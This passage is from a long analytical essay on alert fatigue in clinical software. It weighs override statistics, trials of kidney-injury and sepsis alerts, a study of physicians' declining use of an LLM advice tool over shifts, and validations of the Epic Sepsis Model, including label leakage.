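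The pattern for drug alerts was similar but weaker, partly because acceptance was already near zero and could hardly fall. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, a more than fourfold difference after adjustment. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, or may rely more on drug advice because they have less training in pharmacology. The second suggestion sounds like discounting, with physicians trusting their own knowledge over the software.

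The researchers interpret their results as support for overload combined with a high share of uninformative alerts. The result for repeats seems to fit discounting at least as well, because a clinician who has already considered a warning about a patient learns little from seeing it again. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of a reminder's repeats if they had overridden it the first time, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it. That suggests a settled view of the patient, or a settled habit, more than random lapses of attention.

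Clinicians were 91% more likely to accept *reminders* for each additional *drug alert* they received per encounter. This does not fit a simple version of overload, in which every alert uses up some of a limited supply of attention and more drug alerts should lead clinicians to accept fewer reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that the result reflects a factor they did not measure, such as patients who take many medicines.

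Cause and effect may also be reversed. A reminder about an overdue test can return at the next visit if nobody orders the test, so clinicians who ignore reminders would receive more of them, and more repeats. The finding that workload had no effect is also weaker than it sounds. A yearly count of patients doesn't show whether a clinician's days were calm or frantic, or whether a clinician with few patients was unhurried or just worked part-time. The researchers also had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

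Ancker and colleagues also cite other studies with conflicting results on whether receiving more alerts makes people pay less attention. When expert reviewers examined overridden warnings about interactions with warfarin, the only factor associated with an inappropriate override was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. In a randomised trial of public health messages, each extra message per week lowered recipients' odds of remembering the content by 41%. But Bryant and colleagues found no correlation between the number of alerts physicians received and the share they overrode, and an influential systematic review found none across studies.

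Override rates are a poor way to settle this because they can fall even when nobody pays more attention. After a children's hospital switched off irrelevant interaction alerts, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The same drop would occur with no change in attention if the hospital had removed half of its alerts and pharmacists had been overriding every one of those. For every 1,000 alerts before the change, 930 overrides would become 430 overrides of 500 alerts, or 86%. The warfarin result is more convincing because it concerns overrides that reviewers judged wrong.

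### Does the response to a new alert fade?

Ancker and colleagues tested desensitisation with alerts that clinicians had not seen before. Only six new reminders had run for long enough and reached enough people to be included, and the analysis covered 46 clinicians. Responses to the 2012 reminder about flu vaccine for patients over 65 peaked early and then fell, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Responses to two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

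A study by Embi and Leonard, which Ancker and colleagues cite, found that physicians' response to trial-recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, a decline that did not appear in the New York data. *Physicians' perceptions of an electronic health record-based clinical trial alert approach* describes an earlier alert of this kind at the Cleveland Clinic. The software compared each patient's record with a diabetes trial's entry criteria. If they matched, it reminded the physician about the trial and helped refer interested patients to the trial's coordinator, though physicians could ignore the alert.

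Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Responding to a recruitment alert is extra work done mainly for research, so physicians' goodwill may run out sooner than it does with a vaccine reminder. Willing patients may also join a trial early, so physicians get more and more alerts about people who have already said no. In that case the later alerts really would be less useful, and the falling response would reflect discounting.

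The New York clinicians may also have been desensitised before the study began. They were already getting thousands of reminders a year, so a new one may have looked like all the others from the start. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, point out that fatigue from one type of alert may lower the response to other types. Clinicians already numb to reminders would respond to a new one at a low, steady rate, roughly as Ancker and colleagues found. A better test would follow clinicians who are new to the software itself.

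New alerts rarely appear alone in a hospital. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a trial of fluid restriction in heart failure that used alerts to recruit patients in 2023. On days when physicians received an enrolment alert, they also saw a median of 28 unrelated alerts.

Long-term trends also fit more than one explanation. Légat and colleagues cite a study of two academic medical centres where the override rate for drug allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Physicians might have grown used to the alerts, but they might equally have been receiving more of them, or worse ones.

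### What general practitioners describe

*Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (Gani, Litchfield and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies of general practitioners' attitudes to alerts and reminders, five of them from the United Kingdom. In the interviews, GPs described overload. One spoke of "a box here, a box there, a box everywhere", on a screen so busy that she could not see or answer everything. Another compared a pop-up to somebody bursting into the consulting room.

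Some GPs ignored reminders that they had read and understood. A GP might have six or seven reminders for a single patient, work through three or four, and then leave one about anticoagulation (treatment to prevent blood clots) because dealing with it would take another five or ten minutes of the consultation. The GP needed a longer appointment or somebody else to do the work, so a less intrusive design would not have changed that decision.

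Other physicians doubted the alerts' content. One said that doctors are "inherently distrustful" of advice not backed by trials, and GPs in an Australian study had found interactions in printed textbooks that their software missed. Some also worried that if they relied on reminders, they would lose their knowledge of individual patients, including the ability to tell at once whether someone they see regularly is well.

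One GP had seen some warnings so often that he knew them before they appeared, which he called educational. None of the explanations predicts this effect of repetition. In a computer log, his quick dismissals would look like desensitisation, although he had learned the information in the alerts. Another GP thought that even an alert she dismissed immediately made her consider the risk for a "millisecond". A quick dismissal can therefore have several meanings, but these accounts reflect GPs' beliefs about their own behaviour, which cannot establish how often each reason applies.

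### Attention over a shift

A 2026 study in a busy emergency department recorded how physicians' use of SHAKED, an AI tool that offered advice from several large language models, changed with the hours they had worked. Over four weeks, researchers followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which appeared in *Nature Medicine*.

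Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a physician would open SHAKED by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a physician with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight. Use also fell from 68% to 30% over the course of the study.

Inaccurate advice is an unlikely reason, because expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs from the tool as clinically appropriate. But correct advice can still repeat what a physician already knows. The odds that physicians used the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests they kept opening it where they expected it to help.

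Yesil attributes the tool's falling use to shift fatigue. Fatigue plausibly explains the decline within a shift, though more crowding or different tasks in later hours may also contribute. It does not explain the decline from week to week, since physicians start each shift afresh. That decline could reflect fading novelty or a growing sense that the tool was seldom worth the time. The average stay was 4.9 hours in both units, so physicians saw no obvious benefit from using it.

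SHAKED also differs from an alert because physicians had to choose to open it, so the study measured how willing they were to seek advice. An interruptive alert would have appeared in the eighth hour whether they wanted it or not. They might have dismissed it unread, but we cannot tell from this study how often.

### How could a hospital measure alert fatigue?

A hospital that wants to reduce alert fatigue first needs to know whether it has any. Only one of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined gave an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether it is present. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy, so it measured a suspected cause of fatigue instead of fatigue itself.

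Ray and colleagues propose a different measure of alert fatigue. Reviewers would judge how often physicians respond appropriately to alerts, counting a justified override as appropriate. After establishing a baseline, they would keep measuring and adjust for other influences on physicians' responses, such as seasonal changes in workload. A statistically significant and lasting fall from the baseline would indicate alert fatigue, and the size of the fall would measure its severity.

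This clearly improves on override rates, because physicians who dismiss useless alerts would not count as fatigued. Ray and colleagues also suggest comparing types of alert. If physicians override every type at a similarly high rate, fatigue is a likely cause. If most of their wrong dismissals involve one type, they may be misjudging its importance, or the alert may be badly designed. Showing that alert less often could do harm by removing correct warnings, and the hospital might do better to show more clearly how serious the risk is.

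The researchers say the measure is hypothetical and still needs testing. A hospital using it would miss alert fatigue if physicians had stopped reading alerts before measurement began, as may have happened in the New York clinics, because their rate would start low and stay low.

The measure could also barely change if physicians stopped paying attention to alerts completely. In the Seoul emergency department that Park and colleagues studied, so few alerts were relevant that dismissing them all unread would have lowered physicians' rate of appropriate responses only from 94% to 93%. A hospital with many irrelevant alerts therefore needs to track the relevant ones separately, which takes a lot of chart review because they are rare.

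Few hospitals have such data when they decide which alerts to switch on. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users*, a survey study about the design of medication alerts, notes that there is little evidence on how many irrelevant alerts prescribers can tolerate. Without that evidence, many hospitals have simply enabled the main types of alert their software offers.

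## Do alerts make patients safer?

Alerts usually change what physicians do by a few percentage points, but only a few trials have found that patients do better as a result, and many did not measure patient outcomes.

### Behaviour, errors and harm

Researchers can test an alert by recording what clinicians do, such as whether they cancel an order. They can also count medication errors, which requires judging whether each order was wrong, or count the patients who are harmed or die.

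A good result on one of these measures does not guarantee a good result on the next. If the physician in the propranolol example had cancelled her order, a study of behaviour would have recorded a success, even though she had made no error and the patient would have gone without a suitable drug. Catching a real error may not prevent harm either. In Brigham's intensive care units, most of the inappropriate high-dose orders that got past an alert never reached the patient anyway.

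Most studies of prescribing alerts measure changes in prescribing but not what happens to patients. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies. Prescribing improved in 58, but only 11 of the 69 reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Only 13 of the studies were randomised trials, and three of these reported patient outcomes. One found a shorter stay in intensive care, another found a lower risk of injury, and the third found no benefit.

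Prescribing improved in 89% of the non-randomised studies but in only 62% of the randomised trials, which provide stronger evidence. Many of the non-randomised studies compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced an alert, so any improvement could have had other causes. Only 12 of the 56 allowed for seasonal changes.

Trials of other kinds of decision support have a similar gap. In the preprint *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)*, Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024) examined 106 randomised trials. In 60 of them, the main outcome measured only the care that clinicians gave.

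### How much does decision support improve care?

The best estimate of how much decision support improves care comes from *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020), which combined 122 trials covering 1.2 million patients. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so decision support would raise the figure to about 45%.

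Results varied widely around the average. A quarter of the trials found improvements of 10 to 62 points, and chance explains only a small part of the variation. Care improved much more for children than for adults, but even after allowing for this, Kwan and colleagues could not explain why some systems worked so much better than others.

Thirty of the trials also reported a yes-or-no clinical outcome, such as reaching a blood pressure target, bleeding or dying. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. In a quarter of these trials, patients with decision support did at least 0.7 points worse.

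Simple arithmetic shows why an effect on patients is likely to be small:

change in outcome = change in the share of patients who get the care × benefit of that care

Suppose the recommended care prevents a bad outcome in one in 20 of the patients who receive it. An alert that brings this care to an additional 5.8% of patients would then prevent a bad outcome in 0.29% of all patients (5.8% × 5%), or about one in 345.

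An effect of this size could be worth having if the alert adds little burden, but it is very hard to detect. If 10% of patients normally had the bad outcome, a trial would need about 155,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9.7%. Most alert trials are far smaller, so when one finds no benefit to patients, there may still be a small benefit or a small harm.

### Blocking a dangerous prescription

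Kwan's average comes mostly from alerts that physicians could dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that was difficult to dismiss. They chose warfarin combined with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in Pablo Garcia's overdose, because the two together can cause serious bleeding. Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions proven to be important.

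The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two medical centres in Philadelphia to the new alert or to the usual procedure, which relied on pharmacists. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls the alert a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the near-hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

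After six months, the university's review board ended the trial because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had waited for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None of them came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the new alert was so obviously better that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. The hospitals abandoned the alert, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016).

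The definition of success partly explains how an alert could perform so well and still cause trouble. If a clinician gave up on a drug her patient needed, that would have counted as a "desired response" as long as she didn't place the order within ten minutes. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year received both drugs, some of them with good reason, such as patients with HIV.

If clinicians in the near-hard-stop group had responded like the control group, they would have held back about 26 orders. They held back 111, which is 85 more, or about 21 for every delayed treatment. Whether holding back those extra orders justified the delays depends on how many of them would have led to a bleed, and a trial with 342 alerts was much too small to show this.

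A hard stop can prevent the reflexive dismissals that come with alert fatigue, but it also obstructs appropriate overrides, so it suits orders that are almost never right. This combination was dangerous enough to seem a good candidate, but exceptions appeared within six months.

### The kidney-injury trial

Acute kidney injury is a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It affects about 15% of hospital patients. It causes no symptoms of its own, and physicians record it in fewer than half of cases. Many hospitals in the United States and the NHS introduced alerts for it before anyone had good evidence that the alerts helped patients.

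*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up alert for the condition on 6,030 adults in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System. The software randomly assigned each patient to an alert or to usual care. For patients in the alert group, the pop-up appeared when anyone who could write orders opened the chart. It linked to a set of low-risk tests but gave no advice about the individual patient. Clinicians who indicated that they agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis did not see the pop-up again for 48 hours.

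Clinicians noticed the alert. They recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients in the alert group, compared with 63% under usual care, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4%, compared with 34.8%. But within 14 days, about the same share of patients in each group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died (21.3% with the alert and 20.9% under usual care).

The deaths differed by type of hospital:

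| Deaths within 14 days | Alert | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

About 32 patients in the non-teaching hospitals' alert group would have died at the usual-care rate, so there were roughly 27 extra deaths. The safety board did not see this pattern during the trial because its analyses combined all the hospitals.

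Wilson and colleagues looked for a cause and suspected that clinicians had given too much fluid, but accounting for fluids did not reduce the association with death. Neither did accounting for medication, kidney consultations, the type of clinician who received the alert or the number of other alerts. Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021) quotes Wilson as saying, "We don't have one clear culprit to explain the bad outcomes."

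The researchers also suggest causes they could not test. The alert may have distracted clinicians from more important care, or led them to act for fear of a lawsuit. Larger hospitals may have had other safeguards, for instance against wrong doses, that caught the resulting mistakes. With only 92 deaths in the two hospitals, the analysis could easily have missed a cause that contributed to some of them.

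The other possible explanation is chance. The researchers decided to compare teaching with non-teaching hospitals only after seeing that results varied, and there are 31 ways to divide six hospitals into two groups. A test of whether the effect on deaths varied across the six hospitals, regardless of grouping, gave a P value of 0.05. Variation at least that large would occur about one time in 20 if the alert had the same effect everywhere. Adjusting for differences between the patients lowered the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58. If the 11% lower risk in the teaching hospitals is probably noise, some of the increase in the non-teaching hospitals may be too.

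However, the P value for the extra deaths was 0.003, and the researchers had planned the comparison of individual hospitals before alerts began at either of the affected ones. The death rate in the usual-care group matched the 8.6% recorded at the same hospitals two years earlier, so that group did not have unusually few deaths. Wilson and colleagues had also found slightly more deaths with alerts in a previous trial (7.7% compared with 7.1%), though a difference this small is very weak evidence.

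I would not conclude from this that kidney alerts kill patients. But the researchers ran the trial without patients' consent on the assumption that an informational alert carried minimal risk, and that assumption now looks doubtful.

A specific alert might work where a vague one fails, so in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) paired an alert for kidney injury with a care bundle, a set of recommended steps. In their trial of 2,208 hospital patients in China, clinicians diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but patients did no better.

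A later meta-analysis is a little more favourable. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*. They found no reduction in deaths with alerts, but kidney injury was less likely to get worse. Patients were also more likely to receive dialysis, which could mean better care or unnecessary treatment.

### The SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts

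Sepsis is a more promising target because delay is dangerous and antibiotics can treat the underlying infection. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the SCREEN trial, which included 60,055 patients at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between October 2019 and July 2021.

The alert used a simple score based on fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. It appeared when a patient had at least two of these signs within 12 hours. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the bedside nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it.

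The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the intervention, at a randomly assigned time. All 45 wards began with a silent alert that only the researchers could track. About every two months, the alert became visible on five more wards. Most patients without visible alerts were therefore in hospital early in the trial, and most patients with them were there later, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

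Critical Care Reviews, which summarises intensive care trials, reports that 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) in the screening group died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) in the group without screening. But after adjustment for the time period and differences between wards and patients, the risk of death was 15% lower with screening (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

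Both results could be right if the later patients were sicker. More of them had Covid-19 on admission (11.8% compared with 5.2%) and more had weakened immune systems (22.7% compared with 15.8%). The adjusted result implies that about 1,100 patients in the screening group, or 3.7%, would have died without the alert. That rate is plausible in a pandemic, but the benefit then depends entirely on a statistical model separating the effect of the alert from the effect of Covid-19, at a time when hospitals were turning some of the wards into intensive care units.

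Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* calls the benefit minuscule and objects that the trial counted only deaths in hospital. That objection is fair, because a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor. The article also uses the raw death rates to calculate that hospitals would have to screen 1,000 patients to prevent one death. This is a mistake, because the raw death rate was slightly higher with screening. The trial's own estimate, based on the adjusted result, is 206 patients.

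Screening also led to more treatment. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% had intravenous fluids ordered within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when it was silent. New antibiotics during the ward stay rose from 72.2% to 80.8%.

Some complications also became more common with screening. After adjustment, the odds of a new *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on, were 30% higher. The odds of starting dialysis or a similar treatment were 20% higher, and the odds of an emergency call for the resuscitation team were 24% higher. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality*, a summary of the trial, cautions that the extra calls may not mean more cardiac arrests. But fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, and fewer acquired drug-resistant bacteria.

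Taken at face value, these results mean that for every 1,000 patients screened, about five fewer died in hospital, seven more started dialysis or a similar treatment, and one more caught *C. difficile*. Most patients would accept that trade-off. If screening did not prevent deaths, they would have had extra treatment for little benefit. But any doubt about the mortality result because of the adjustment also applies to the harms, because they come from similar models and the same changing mix of patients.

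### Newer evidence

Studies since SCREEN have been fairly encouraging, though they concern different systems. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a 2025 study of 718,000 patients in four NHS trusts, used records from before and after sepsis screening tools were introduced. The researchers adjusted for existing trends and found that deaths fell significantly in two of the three trusts that introduced a tool. The study was not randomised, so other changes in those trusts could have contributed.

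A recent trial tested CONCERN, a system that estimates hospital patients' risk of deterioration from nurses' records. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and writes more notes. The software uses the frequency and timing of these checks to update a risk score every hour (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*). Clinicians see the risk as green, yellow or red (Liu, JournalFeed).

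In a cluster-randomised trial of 60,893 hospital stays, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, patients whose teams had access to CONCERN had a 35.6% lower risk of death and an 11.2% shorter stay. This effect is far larger than usual for decision support, and I would want to see it repeated elsewhere before expecting it from other systems. CONCERN may have an advantage over a kidney alert because it passes on a judgement that a nurse has begun to make but the physician may not have heard.

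*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, describes a smaller randomised project with 598 emergency patients who had sepsis. In the intervention group, a warning flag appeared in the record and a pharmacist received an automatic message. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and median days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks rose from 22.5 to 24.1.

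### Why do some alerts help?

Accuracy alone does not explain the difference. The Yale kidney alert had a positive predictive value of 99.8%, with only 11 of the 6,030 patients turning out not to have kidney injury, but it did not help. SCREEN used a crude three-item score and may have saved lives. An alert can be correct about a diagnosis even when the physician has nothing useful to do about it.

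Giving clinicians a clear action seems to matter more. In Kwan's analysis, systems that let clinicians carry out the recommendation directly from the alert improved care by 4.4 points more than other systems. Systems that required a reason for declining improved it by 4.8 points more than those that didn't, though the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 9.6. These comparisons are between different trials, so the hospitals with these systems may have differed in other ways.

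The action an alert recommends also has to work. Li's kidney alert came with specific steps, and clinicians followed more of them, but patients did not benefit. Wilson and colleagues point out that acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment. Antibiotics for sepsis do work, so an alert that brings them forward has a better chance of helping.

Even then, the alert has to arrive early enough to change the patient's care. The pharmacist project saved 42 minutes. The same 2026 review describes a trial at a Thai hospital in which a sepsis alert shortened the median time to antibiotics from 50 minutes to 46. The staff there were already fast, and four minutes probably makes little difference to most patients.

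Who receives the alert may also matter. The Yale alert reached a median of seven clinicians per patient, so each could assume that somebody else would deal with it, and it went to no nurses or pharmacists. SCREEN included nurses, and the pharmacist project notified the person who could prepare the antibiotic. A direct test would change only who receives the alert. Columbia University has completed such a trial in emergency departments. *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* describes its comparison of alerts to nurses, to prescribing clinicians and to both.

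These explanations fit a handful of trials that also differed in disease, country and staffing. Kwan and colleagues reviewed 122 trials and still concluded that finding a system that works is largely trial and error.

### Has any trial shown that alert fatigue harms patients?

None of these trials showed that alert fatigue caused harm, and few could have. Only 14 of the 96 alert trials reviewed by Chen, Wilson and colleagues measured alert fatigue or asked users about it, and only six of all 106 trials in the review mentioned what other decision support the hospital had. Kwan and colleagues found that 19 of 129 trials mentioned fatigue in their design. Systems designed with fatigue in mind improved care by 1.7 points more than the rest, but the confidence interval (−3.5 to 6.8) is too wide to show whether the design helped.

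The Yale trial came closest. When Wilson and colleagues accounted for how many other alerts clinicians received, the association between the kidney alert and death did not change. This is evidence against an excess of other alerts as the explanation for the deaths. It does not show whether the kidney alert itself led clinicians to miss other warnings, such as one about a dangerous drug.

The trial's design would have hidden most of that effect. The same clinicians treated patients in both groups, so if the pop-ups wore them out, patients in the usual-care group would have suffered too, and the comparison would have shown no difference. Randomising clinicians or whole wards avoids much of this problem, but the researchers still have to count harms unrelated to the alert they are testing.

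Without such evidence, a trial that finds no benefit is hard to interpret. The advice may have been useless, or tired physicians may have ignored good advice. A hospital would remove the alert in the first case and other alerts in the second.

Successful trials are also limited because each measures the effect of adding a single alert, often with training and close attention from the researchers, while a hospital may run hundreds at once. If each new alert makes physicians pay slightly less attention to the others, the alerts' combined benefit will be smaller than the sum of the benefits found in separate trials. An alert does more harm than good if it leads physicians to miss warnings that would have prevented more injuries than the new alert prevents.

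The evidence that alert fatigue harms patients comes from incidents like Pablo Garcia's overdose and from observational research, such as the study of overridden warfarin warnings. Researchers could test this properly by switching off low-value alerts on randomly chosen wards, leaving the important alerts on everywhere, and counting the injuries that the important alerts are meant to prevent. Such injuries are rare, so the trial would need many hospitals, but each hospital would only have to switch off some of its alerts.

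## Do sepsis risk scores tell physicians anything they do not already know?

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis score that gave physicians almost no useful warning before they began acting on their own suspicions. Its replacement does better but still produces roughly three to seven false alerts for each true one, and its effect on deaths is unknown.

### How does a record become an alert?

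Epic Systems sells electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates a score between 0 and 100 for each patient every 15 or 20 minutes. The first version was a penalised logistic regression. This kind of model gives each item in the record a weight, adds the weights that apply to the patient, and converts the total, *z*, into a risk:

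risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

The formula keeps the risk between 0 and 1 however large or small the total is. "Penalised" means training favours small weights, so the model is less likely to learn coincidences in the records used to build it.

Suppose the total is −5 for a patient with nothing unusual in the record. A fast heartbeat adds 1.0, low blood pressure adds 1.2, and an order for antibiotics adds 1.5. (These weights are invented.)

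| What the record contains | *z* | Risk of sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | −5.0 | 0.7% |
| Fast heartbeat and low blood pressure | −2.8 | 5.7% |
| The same signs and an antibiotic order | −1.3 | 21.4% |

If the score is the percentage risk of sepsis, a hospital with a threshold of 5 would alert the physician as soon as the patient's vital signs changed. It would also alert her about every other patient with the same two signs, and only about one in 18 of them would have sepsis. With a threshold of 6, she would not get those alerts, but she would be alerted about this patient only after she had ordered the antibiotics. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

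### What did the first large independent test find?

The model's 33% sensitivity and 12% positive predictive value, mentioned earlier, come from a 2021 University of Michigan study that compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's information sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

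With a threshold of 6, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Physicians would have had to deal with about seven false alerts for each true one (6,128 ÷ 843), even if they assessed each patient only once. If they had reassessed patients every time the score was high, they would have made 109 assessments to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation.

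Many of the true alerts would have been redundant. Of the 843 septic patients the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. Physicians would therefore have received 38 alerts (6,971 ÷ 183) for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up. They also gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the septic patients the model missed.

Epic defended the model by citing the same 183 patients, whom it said clinicians might otherwise have missed. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company also objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. It said their low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, while a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses.

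The complaint about the threshold is only partly convincing. A higher threshold should have reduced the false alerts, but 6 was within Epic's recommended range. The model missed two-thirds of septic patients at 6 and would have missed more at a higher threshold. The AUC would have stayed at 0.63 because it summarises performance across all thresholds.

Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The reduction could have had other causes, such as a wider campaign to treat sepsis faster.

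Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the disagreement with Epic to differing definitions, not to an error in Epic's analysis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened.

Other hospitals' results were close to Michigan's on average but varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65 for the first version. Chance explained almost none of the variation between hospitals (heterogeneity was 99.7%).

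### Was the model following the physicians?

Epic's choice of onset time created a problem because a physician who orders blood cultures, antibiotics or a lactate test (lactate often rises in severe sepsis) probably already suspects an infection. If a model uses such orders to calculate its score, the score will rise because the physician has acted. Researchers call this label leakage because the model's inputs contain information about the answer. In the invented example, the physician's antibiotic order raised the patient's risk from 5.7% to 21.4%.

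In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how well the first version of the model predicted sepsis before clinicians acted. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 84.8% of the septic cases, clinicians had ordered cultures, lactate, antibiotics or intravenous fluids before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, using fewer of its scores each time.

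| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the clinicians' first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The middle row is close to the 2021 result. Before the first order, the model did no better than chance, and physicians would have received 19 false alerts for each true one.

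Label leakage is only one reason for the drop, since records also contain less information early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Sepsis is therefore hard to predict from early records even without leakage, and leakage probably explains part of the Epic model's larger fall, from 0.62 to 0.47.

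The test may also have slightly understated the model's accuracy. It used each patient's highest score, and septic patients, whose scores counted only until the first order, had less time to reach a high score than patients followed until discharge. Even so, the model seems unlikely to have alerted many physicians to sepsis they did not already suspect.

A late alert is one more interruption for the physician who has already placed the orders, but it may inform a nurse or pharmacist who does not know what the physician suspects. The SCREEN trial's crude score may have helped partly in this way.

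### Is the new version better?

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients. The model predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international standard that requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs, so it no longer depends on billing codes.

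The best evidence on this version comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Andrew Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026). They examined 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. At each system, they set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of septic patients. (Andrew Wong is not the Adrian Wong who studied overrides at Brigham.)

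| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians' first relevant order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Median warning before clinicians acted, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

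The new version outperformed the old one at all four systems, where the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before the clinicians' first order. When it identified a septic patient, the alert typically came hours before anyone acted. The 2021 figures therefore do not describe the current product, but they may still describe what many physicians see. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were using the original model, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new one.

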